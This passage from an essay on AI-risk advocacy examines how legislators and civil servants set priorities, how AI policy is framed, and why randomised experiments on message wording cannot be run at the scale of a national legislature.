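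*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP research centre, reports that state legislators respond to national politicians and to constituents, especially politically engaged partisans. A message that appeals to the average American could therefore fail in a legislature if party activists dislike it.

Experts seem to have more influence than the public on the details of AI policy. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a doctoral dissertation on American AI policy, concludes that the public did not play a key role in drawing attention to AI's social and ethical effects or in shaping specific policies. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) lists economics, geopolitics and ethics as the most prominent framings of AI for policymakers. A civil servant used to those categories may not know which department should handle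 a warning about extinction.

Jacobson and colleagues describe how, in the early years, this uncertainty about where AI belongs let advocates attach it to whichever policy area was least divisive, a tactic they call "subsystem shopping". A bill on insurance pricing might win votes from both parties when a bill on policing would split them. A public poll wouldn't measure this advantage, because the choice of policy area affects which legislators and lobbyists get involved as well as how the issue sounds.

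### The experiment nobody can run

Even if a group like ControlAI randomised its pitch, there may be too few national politicians to measure the effect of wording reliably. Suppose 10% of legislators respond to a plain email and 13% to a story. A researcher would need about 1,800 legislators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Congress has 535 members and the House of Commons has 650. A ministry's AI team is smaller still, and its members talk to each other, so those who received one message would soon hear about the other.

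Most of the experiments also measure opinions within minutes. Ashkinaze and colleagues questioned participants right after the writing task. Nobody knows whether the Harvard audience still put the risk at 70% a month later. A law can take years to pass, and in that time legislators hear from lobbyists, read about new incidents and sometimes lose their seats.

Experiments can't randomise the events of 2014 to 2026, such as the release of ChatGPT or Hinton's resignation from Google. The closest substitutes are cases where the same people judged different versions of the warning. In 2016, for example, Obama's officials set aside the version about superintelligence but took up the one about a cleaning robot.
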